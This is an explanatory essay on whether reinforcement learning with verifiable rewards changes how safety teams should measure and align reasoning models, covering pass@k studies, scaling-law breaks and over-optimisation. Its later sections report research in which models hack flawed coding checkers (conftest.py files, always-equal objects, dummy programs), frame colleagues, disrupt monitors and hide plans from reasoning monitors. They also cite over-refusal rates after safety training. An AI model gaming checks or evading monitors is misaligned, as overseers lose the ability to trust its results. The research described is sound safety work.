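Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30%, against 5% for the base model. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model averages only 50% because it almost always solves the first and never the second. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

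In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR-trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have generated those solutions.

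A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer may guess it by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding was a further check, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on R1's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. So a student can acquire abilities from a stronger teacher even if, as they conclude, the RLVR of the time mostly sharpened what the base model could already do.

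The best objection concerns long tasks. A commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* imagines a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model completes the task two times in three, even though it has learned no new steps. Another participant replies that such gains soon stop, once the individual steps are reliable.

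Much of the dispute therefore depends on the choice of k. Yue and colleagues grant that even random typing would produce a correct solution with an astronomical number of attempts, so they keep k within practical limits. At k = 256, the base model in the 20-step example would succeed about 0.02% of the time, and anyone using their test would conclude that training had added an ability. Epoch AI says that more reinforcement learning has, in practice, let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of computation at the time of use.

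Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the training runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short. They used prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to train a small model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and reported that long training can extend the range of problems a model solves. In Zhu and colleagues' figures, the two ProRL models had changed 62–64% of their stored weights, compared with 46–55% for three other models from the same starting point. This fits the view that longer training changes a model more, though changed weights needn't mean new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a planned sequence of problems, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing the test with measures of breadth and depth.

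More recent work partly supports both sides. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal features of small Qwen models during training. The features that strengthened most concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. Boosting those features in the model before reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% achieved with reinforcement learning. Much of the early gain seems to have come from presenting answers in a form that the checker could read.

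They also picked out 29 GSM8K problems that another small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the untrained version more attempts:

| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

School mathematics, however, is a weak test of whether training can add an ability, since even a small model already has most of what it needs. When Du and colleagues trained the first model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with formatting ignored. Short training on easy problems mostly brings out existing skills, but long training appears to add something. On tasks with many steps, the difference between bringing out a skill and adding one may matter little in practice.

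### Which measure matters for alignment?

The four measures disagree. Reinforcement learning took most of the computing power for Composer 1.5, but it supplies a tiny fraction of the information, and its effect on the weights looks large or small depending on the number format. Its share of behaviour can't be given as a single figure, because the effects of pretraining and RLVR depend on each other. A reasoning model would be useless without pretraining and much worse without RLVR.

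A safety team can ask more narrowly which signal shapes the model's behaviour in situations where the old safety training gave no examples. Suppose raters taught a model to refuse dangerous requests in conversation, and engineers then trained it on coding tasks with automatic tests. A customer asks it to make a failing program pass its tests, and the model finds a password that would let it edit them. No rater ever marked an answer to a situation like this. The closest examples in its training are coding attempts that earned a reward whenever the tests passed. Those pass-or-fail rewards may determine what the model does, unless what it learned in conversation carries over.

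The team could find out by saving a copy of the model before and after each training stage and testing every copy in the same unfamiliar situations. If the behaviour changes between two copies, the stage in between is responsible. The KL divergence between the copies would also be informative if the team measured it in those situations and not just on the training tasks.

Even if RLVR adds no new abilities, it can make a rare bad behavior common. Suppose the starting model edits the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and the reward makes this routine. In Yue and colleagues' terms, the model has only become more reliable at something it could already do. But a team that had watched the starting model make 100 attempts would have had a 90% chance of seeing no test edits.

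With 3,000 attempts, the team would have had a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Before any reinforcement learning, the team could therefore run the starting model many times on the planned training tasks and look for bad behaviour that the checker would reward. This would give warning only of behaviour that the starting model already shows occasionally. It would almost certainly miss a plan that needed 20 unlikely steps in a row.

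## Do breaks in scaling laws mark a new kind of training?

Developers often forecast a large model's performance before paying to train it. They train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend the curve to the size they can afford. The fourth criterion counts a break in a scaling law as a paradigm shift. This criterion is quantitative and has an existing forecasting method, so a safety team has good reason to hope that it works.

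### Offset and slope

The simplest scaling law for pretraining is a power law:

L = A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. C is the amount of computation used in training, and engineers fit the constants A and α to their results. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log C, so the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A sets the line's height, or offset, and α sets its slope. The slope is usually shallow. If α is 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much computation.

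A better training method can lower A, raise α, or do both. If α is 0.05 and a new method cuts A by 10%, the old method would need (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8, times as much computation to reach the same loss, whatever the size of the model. Suppose instead that a new method raises α from 0.05 to 0.06 without changing A, so the two methods do equally well at C = 1. To match the new method's loss at C, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05) = C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much computation.

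| Computation C | Value of cutting A by 10% | Value of raising α to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| 10^5 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 10^10 | 8 times | 100 times |

An engineer who compared both methods at C = 100 would choose the one with the lower offset, even though the one with the steeper slope performs better at C = 10^10. A lower offset reduces the computing power needed for a given result by a fixed proportion. The steeper slope is the better candidate for a break because it changes how much additional computing power can achieve.

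### Which changes made the slope steeper?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured offsets and slopes for two network designs, the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced the older LSTM and is the basis of today's language models. The researchers trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss because they estimated that no model could remove that part. They also tested a Transformer with 2017-style components.

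| Network | Offset A | Slope α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformer's offset is worse than the LSTM's, so its whole advantage comes from its steeper slope. The two fitted lines cross at around 10^13 operations, below the range of the experiments. At the small end of that range, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. If the lines continue, it would have needed about 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets.

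Later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope of the scaling curve. Most helped less than doubling the computing power would have, and their gains overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law which implied that developers should use most of any extra computation to make models bigger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's law to his team's use of small models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a training setting that should have varied with model size. The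 correction matters more at larger scales, though its effect is not a simple change of slope. Kaplan's law failed because of how researchers had measured it, not because the kind of training had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 made pretraining 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 budgets. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. These figures are extrapolated from tiny models to budgets tens of thousands of times larger, so small errors matter. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by a quarter in either direction moves the total to 485 or 35,860. Researchers also have little experience scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Several earlier studies found that changing the network design or the optimiser made little difference to the slope.

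The experiments also left out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of each year's public recipes and text collections. At 10^19 operations, progress in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 12.0, and progress in recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two studies don't conflict, since Patel and Han's starts after the Transformer's arrival. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would make the slope shallower.

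These results are awkward for the fourth criterion. The LSTM and the Transformer learned from the same signal, the next token. The largest measured change in slope therefore came from a new network design, which may well count as a paradigm shift but isn't a new kind of training.

There is much less evidence about RLVR. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), Forethought says the benefits of RLVR probably grow with scale. Small models have fewer successes to reinforce, and they stop improving much earlier than large ones. But Forethought knows of no clean measurement and calls the question deeply uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. That single figure can't show whether the switch lowered the scaling curve's offset or made its slope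 steeper.

### How to detect a break

A scaling curve can bend even when nobody changes the training. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves by joining several power laws together:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is whatever the engineers increase, such as data or computation. The limit that y approaches is a, b sets the offset, and c₀ is the first slope. The product ∏ has one factor for each break. For the i-th break, dᵢ is the position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ is how gradual that change is.

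The formula is easiest to understand with a single break. When x is far below d₁, the factor is close to 1 and the curve follows the first power law. When x is far above d₁, the factor is close to (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. If c₀ and c₁ are both 0.05 and d₁ is 1,000,000, the slope doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 around d₁.

With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to the smaller runs and tested how well it predicted the largest ones. Their formula gave the best prediction on 75% of language tasks, compared with 10% for the next best formula.

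By this definition, breaks are extremely common, and every plot in the paper includes the region around at least one. They also occur in ordinary pretraining. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares optimisers, fits the loss with a sum of two power laws because a single one isn't flexible enough. The sum bends as compute increases because the term that shrinks faster contributes less and less. If every bend counted as a paradigm shift, almost every training run would contain one.

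Sharp breaks are rarer, but they pose a more serious problem for prediction. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples, but they could predict the later part of the curve only if they included networks trained on at least 720. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, they needed data from 415 examples onwards. Runs that stop well short of a sharp break may therefore contain no usable sign of it.

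AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes another way to look for breaks, which the group applied to the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump in "years of progress at previous rates". If a record had been rising by 2 points a year and then suddenly rose 30 points above its trend, the jump would equal 15 years of progress.

The group examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly gained more than a century of progress at once. Another five gained between ten and a hundred years. These figures probably exaggerate how common such jumps are, because the group started from about ninety suggested examples of possibly abrupt change.

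The result also depends on how the researcher draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it compared them with one straight line through the whole history, but it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divided the history into several straight lines. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar problem with baselines. Their example is Transformers that use the "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each token. As developers train larger versions, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two compared with ordinary Transformers.

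### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually follows an S-shaped curve when the computation axis is logarithmic. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study it. Their formula, with one letter changed to avoid confusion, is:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

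R(C) is the share of unseen problems the model solves after an amount of training C. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of training that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 61%, and reaches the midpoint after 2,000 hours of chip time, with B = 2. It solves about 46% of the problems after 2,000 hours, 55% after 4,000 and 59% after 8,000, so the second doubling adds less than the first.

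The power law and the S-curve describe different quantities, so the change from one to the other isn't a break. The share of problems a model solves can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off however the model was trained. Khatri and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had used similar curves for other measures with an upper limit, such as accuracy. To find a break, researchers would have to plot the same measure before and after the change in training.

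Reinforcement learning can also be quite predictable. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The model's results closely followed the prediction. However, the model was tested on unseen problems from the same collection as its training problems, which makes prediction easier.

The ceiling depends on the recipe, sometimes on details that sound trivial. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision, the MiniMax trick described earlier, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger difference than the roughly 0.02 between repeated runs of the final recipe. If a higher ceiling marked a new kind of training, this numerical fix would count as one. But when Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from their finished recipe, the same-sized model did almost as well. The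 effect of one component depends on the others, as Henderson and Clark would have expected.

Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A team that compared training recipes only in short runs would have rejected both changes.

More recent work makes the shape of the curve less certain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. An S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the results almost perfectly, because a short stretch of an S-curve is nearly straight. The two predictions differed only when the researchers continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the computation. The run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the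 run on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicted.

Predictions also worked better for mathematics than for coding and planning. Many alignment problems concern behaviour outside the training tasks, where these curves seem least reliable. A safety team that saw a good fit in the first 200 steps couldn't tell whether progress was about to slow, even on the tasks developers were measuring.

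In October 2025 Toby Ord, who also compared the information in pretraining and reinforcement learning, used two of OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate how much extra reinforcement learning improves a model. Giving o1 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement. He also made what he called an educated guess that matching the jump between two generations of GPT would take a million times as much.

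Such increases added little to the total computation at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord concluded that the period of large gains for little added computation was almost over. His estimates rest on a few charts from one company, OpenAI, which had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the main chart.

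### Trends over time

AI progress overall doesn't show the slowdown that Ord expected. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and its best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 174, above the trend and 5 points above the previous record. In AI Impacts' terms, that is a jump of at most about four months, whereas a ten-year jump would take 140 points.

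METR tracks another trend, the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to measure each task's length, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

A trend over time plots progress against the date, and many things change between dates, including how much companies spend. A break in such a trend is therefore not a break in a scaling law. Even if progress sped up after OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024, the trend alone doesn't show that reasoning training was the cause.

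Suppose α is 0.05 and developers use 4.1 times as much computation each year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The loss then falls by about 7% a year. If developers then start to multiply computation by 17 each year, the loss falls by about 13% a year. A graph of loss against date would show a clear bend, although the scaling law and the training method had not changed.

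Conversely, if the slope of the scaling law became shallower just as spending sped up, the trend over time might stay straight. This is one way Ord could be right about the poor returns from reinforcement learning even though models kept improving. Better recipes and data could also have offset those poor returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress can change by almost a factor of ten when researchers relax some of their assumptions.

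A safety team can still use the trends to schedule its work. If models can soon work alone for a day instead of an hour, the team needs tests that last a day. But neither trend measures whether an alignment method works.

### A scaling law for over-optimisation

One well-known scaling law does concern alignment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the over-optimisation of reward models. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce those labels. They then trained the language model to score highly on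 one of the smaller reward models, and also recorded its gold score.

The small reward model's score rose throughout training, but the gold score peaked and then fell. With a larger reward model, the gold score peaked later and fell more gently.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with a simple formula:

R(d) = d · (p − q · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants p and q depend on the set-up. The gold score peaks when log d = p/q − 1. If p is 1 and q is 0.5, it peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Training past the peak makes the model worse by the gold score, which is the standard that matters, even though the reward it trains on keeps rising.

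The constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate them from small experiments and stop training before the peak. The law includes the decline, so predicting it doesn't require a break.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later. The updated model agreed with almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward outweighed the main ones. The model did well on the usual tests, and users in a trial preferred it to the old one. Expert testers said something felt off, but no test before release measured flattery.

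### Over-optimisation under newer training

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues extended the law beyond classic RLHF, finding a similar rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and related methods. Lambert sees the same underlying problem in today's reward hacking in RLVR. But the curve for RLVR may not have the same shape.

A language model can exploit a reward model gradually, because the reward model makes many errors of different sizes, but a checking program may have only one serious flaw. The reward and the true success rate rise together until the language model finds that flaw. GRPO then strongly reinforces the rare answers that use it, and true performance could fall within a few updates. Caballero and colleagues could not predict this kind of sharp break from earlier points. If the checker has no flaw that the language model can reach, the true success rate needn't fall.

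Khatri and colleagues report a milder form of divergence. When they trained on small batches, the model's scores kept improving on unseen problems from the training collection but levelled off, without falling, on other benchmarks. The cause may have been overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training problems instead of a general skill. Anyone who tracked only the first set of scores would have thought that training was going well.

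### Do only these curves give warning?

There is a good case that safety teams should ignore breaks in capability curves and watch only for breaks in curves like Gao's, which plot the measured reward beside the real goal and show directly whether the two have separated. The Transformer changed the slope of the pretraining curve without changing what models learned from, while the GPT-4o update caused trouble without any visible break in capability. Caballero and colleagues also hoped that better formulas would help researchers forecast safety problems such as dishonesty, since their formula can describe a measure that improves and then gets worse, which a single power law can't.

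But "only" is too strong. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o before its release by talking to the model. Gao's own law predicts a decline even when the law holds, so a team that waited for the law to break would wait too long.

Plotting such a curve also requires a trustworthy measure of the real goal. Gao and colleagues had one because they treated their largest reward model as correct by definition. Anthropic used an easier check for RLHF. It split its human ratings in half and fit a separate reward model to each half, then trained the language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. This reveals errors specific to one half of the ratings, but not mistakes that all the raters share, such as a weakness for flattery. Nobody has a gold score to plot for tasks that are too difficult for people to judge.

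Many alignment methods don't depend on a reward model. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could fail while the reward and the gold score were both still rising. To detect that, a team would have to plot the monitor's success rate. The team could hide known examples of bad behaviour among ordinary tasks and record what share the monitor catches at each stage of training. If the share fell from 95% to 90% and then 80%, the team would have time to repair the monitor. If it stayed at 95% until the model learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, the team would get no warning from the curve.

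## Which alignment methods kept working on reasoning models?

Since 2025 researchers have tried many alignment methods on reasoning models, and few of the results are a complete success or a complete failure. A monitor that works again after a week of retraining is a much smaller problem than one that nobody can repair, so it helps to grade transfer failure by degrees:

1. Works unchanged: the old tool does about as well on the new model as it did on the old one.
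2. Works after retraining: the old tool does badly, but the same technique succeeds once the team has fitted it to the new model.
3. Works only in some settings: the tool is reliable for some kinds of request or task and unreliable for others.
4. Fails: even a refitted tool is no longer useful.

Only the last degree would make a safety team's skills worthless, as a competence-destroying change does. At the second degree, the team loses a particular tool but still knows how to build another. A method can also need retraining and even then work only in some settings.

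Reasoning models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so an alignment method may fail on them because of the new training or because a more capable model gets around it. To separate these causes, researchers can compare copies of one model before and after reasoning training. But that training also makes the model more capable, so they need another copy that gained similar skills in a different way. They can also apply the same training recipe to models of several sizes, though few studies make all of these comparisons.

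### Refusals after reasoning training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) comes closest to the comparison between copies. It measured how much more harmful models' answers became after training on reasoning tasks with either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. The changes centred on zero with RLVR and were substantially higher with fine-tuning, and this pattern held across base models, sizes and training tasks.

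RLVR caused no statistically significant increase in harmfulness, though the tests could have missed a small one. This result agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than imitation does. RLVR and fine-tuning were both meant to improve reasoning, so better reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the damage from fine-tuning.

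*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), however, describes how models trained on harmless reasoning problems can reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. It also cites four studies from 2025 that found reasoning models less safe than their base models when developers hadn't added safety training designed for reasoning.

Part of the conflict may come from the term "reasoning model", which covers models trained with RLVR, models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, and mixtures of the two. Imitation is a form of supervised fine-tuning, and researchers found in 2024 that fine-tuning an ordinary chatbot on harmless data can weaken its refusals. At least some of the damage may therefore be this known effect of fine-tuning.

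Developers can often restore refusals afterwards. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the way the models organised their reasoning, and uses supervised fine-tuning to change it. The paper reports that a thousand training examples were enough to make models of several sizes safer, and that the benefits carried over to question answering, summarising and other languages. Fine-tuning can evidently restore or damage refusals, depending on the examples.

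*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. Ordinary training rewards a good final answer, but in use a model may have to recover from a bad start. The researchers therefore wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, so that it leaned towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model could earn a high reward only by overriding this opening. The researchers report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals, with no loss of reasoning ability.

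*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a 671-billion-parameter model, the largest in these studies, for safety. It used verifiable rewards, the same general kind of signal that RLVR uses for mathematics. The model outperformed those trained with rival methods, especially on the safety of its reasoning. So the new training signal can also improve safety, at least where a program can check whether a response is safe.

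Size alone hasn't stopped safety training from working either. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the best method for each fault also worked on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size. The study did not test reasoning training, and leading models are far more than 4.7 times the size of small ones. But it does separate the effect of size from the effect of a change in training recipe, which the other studies mostly don't.

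Repaired refusals can still have gaps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through a long text. It tested two safety methods for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. When the harmful request appeared whole, both versions were safe every time. They were less reliable when the model had to work out the request from the fragments. They also refused far more harmless requests:

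| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1.6% |
| After STAR-1 | 36.4% |
| After SafePATH | 41.2% |

The problem with fragments depends on capability as well as training. A model too weak to assemble the fragments would pass the test because it can't carry out the hidden request. As models get better at drawing inferences, refusals triggered mainly by explicit requests will cover a smaller share of what the models can understand.

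Training on written rules might help close this gap, because a model that can reason could apply a rule to a request it hasn't seen before. In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained reasoning models to consult written safety rules in their reasoning before answering. According to *Self-Jailbreaking*, even models with this kind of training remain vulnerable to attacks that exploit their reasoning. The method therefore works only in some settings, but this evidence doesn't show whether it works in more settings than older safety training did.

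### When the checker rewards cheating

The studies of refusals mostly concern training on harmless problems. But RLVR can also reward cheating, and safety researchers worry about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct, such as cheating on code, also becomes dishonest or hostile in unrelated situations.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in models that had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments. Outside researchers couldn't tell whether it was general, because Anthropic's models and much of its training are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a reproduction with open models and tools, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Ai2's Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion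 parameters) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion).

The models trained on programming-contest problems whose checker had three deliberate flaws. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, by exiting early with the code that signals success, or by adding a conftest.py file that changes how the testing software behaves. Passing the tests, whether honestly or by exploiting a flaw, earned 4 points, and writing the reasoning in the right format earned 1. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single attempt.

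To get the models to try these tricks, the researchers told them about the tricks in two ways. In the "prompted" setting, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In the "document" setting, the researchers trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the tricks, then on ordinary instructions, and did not mention the tricks in the prompts during reinforcement learning. Because of a configuration mistake, they also ran a third version that combined the documents with the prompts.

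In the prompted setting, every model learned to cheat at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In the combined setting, all four models learned to cheat.

The researchers then gave the models six tests of misalignment. These included Betley and colleagues' questions from an earlier study of emergent misalignment, a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague, and one in which it could disrupt a monitor. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned answers across the six tests. The table gives the scores the researchers list for individual runs, except for one prompted Olmo 7B run that closely matched the one shown.

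| Setting | Model | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
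| Combined | Olmo 7B, first run | 10.1% | 44% | 2% |
| Combined | Olmo 7B, second run | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
| Combined | Olmo 32B, first run | 5.6% | 16% | 3% |
| Combined | GPT-OSS 20B, second run | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

Most of the average scores lie between 4% and 15%, but a model's results can vary widely between tests. In the first document run, Olmo 7B framed a colleague 65% of the time but averaged 2.4% on the other five tests. In a second run with the same recipe and a different random seed, the framing rate was 39%. The prompted rows come from the most misaligned runs, so they overstate the misalignment of a typical run.

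To separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning on code, the researchers repeated the training with the flaws disabled. In the document setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than this honest version. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its honest version had also become slightly misaligned. The documents themselves were another possible cause, since they had raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic hadn't seen this in its own model.

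The results don't fit a simple pattern in which larger, more capable models become more misaligned. The larger Olmo model scored higher than the smaller one in the prompted setting and lower in the other two. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, showed a minimal increase in the prompted setting and a significant decrease in the combined one. The model families differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion about size.

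The open reproduction also tested inoculation prompting, a safety method in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it won't learn to think of itself as disobedient when it cheats. Anthropic had reported that the method worked. In the reproduction's six runs with Olmo 7B, there was no clear benefit, and the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts. All six runs used a KL penalty, which results from later runs suggested might reduce misalignment, so they are only a weak test of the method.

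### Cheating without wider misalignment

A second 2026 study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got a different result. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on varied, flawed coding tasks. They gave the models no invented documents or prompts describing the tricks, so the models had to discover the flaws themselves. They also left out the KL penalty.

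Both models began to cheat often. In one set of tasks, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick should work everywhere, but GPT-OSS replaced the command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. When asked to write a compression program, a model could store the full data in a separate file and return a short text as the "compressed" version. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, while Kimi's reasoning never included such a statement.

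The habit spread to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess environment in which a model can cheat against a strong program, but it didn't spread far. The models often stopped after trying their first trick, even where a little exploring would have revealed an easy flaw.

Scores were close to zero on the six misalignment tests that Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before the training. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the rates were around 1%. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model during training that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. The model cheated less for a while, then returned to its old rate, and its misalignment scores barely changed.

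They consider several explanations for the difference from earlier work:

- The models may resist emergent misalignment. But both became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour.
- Varied tasks may teach a collection of separate tricks, while a few repeated tricks teach the model that it is a cheat. This is plausible, but Yudelson and Ivanov thought of it after seeing the results and doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.
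- The invented documents may link cheating with malice before reinforcement learning begins. But Anthropic and AISI also saw some misalignment without the documents, when prompts described the tricks.
- The training may have been too weak or badly tuned. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS, though GPT-OSS learned to cheat thoroughly.

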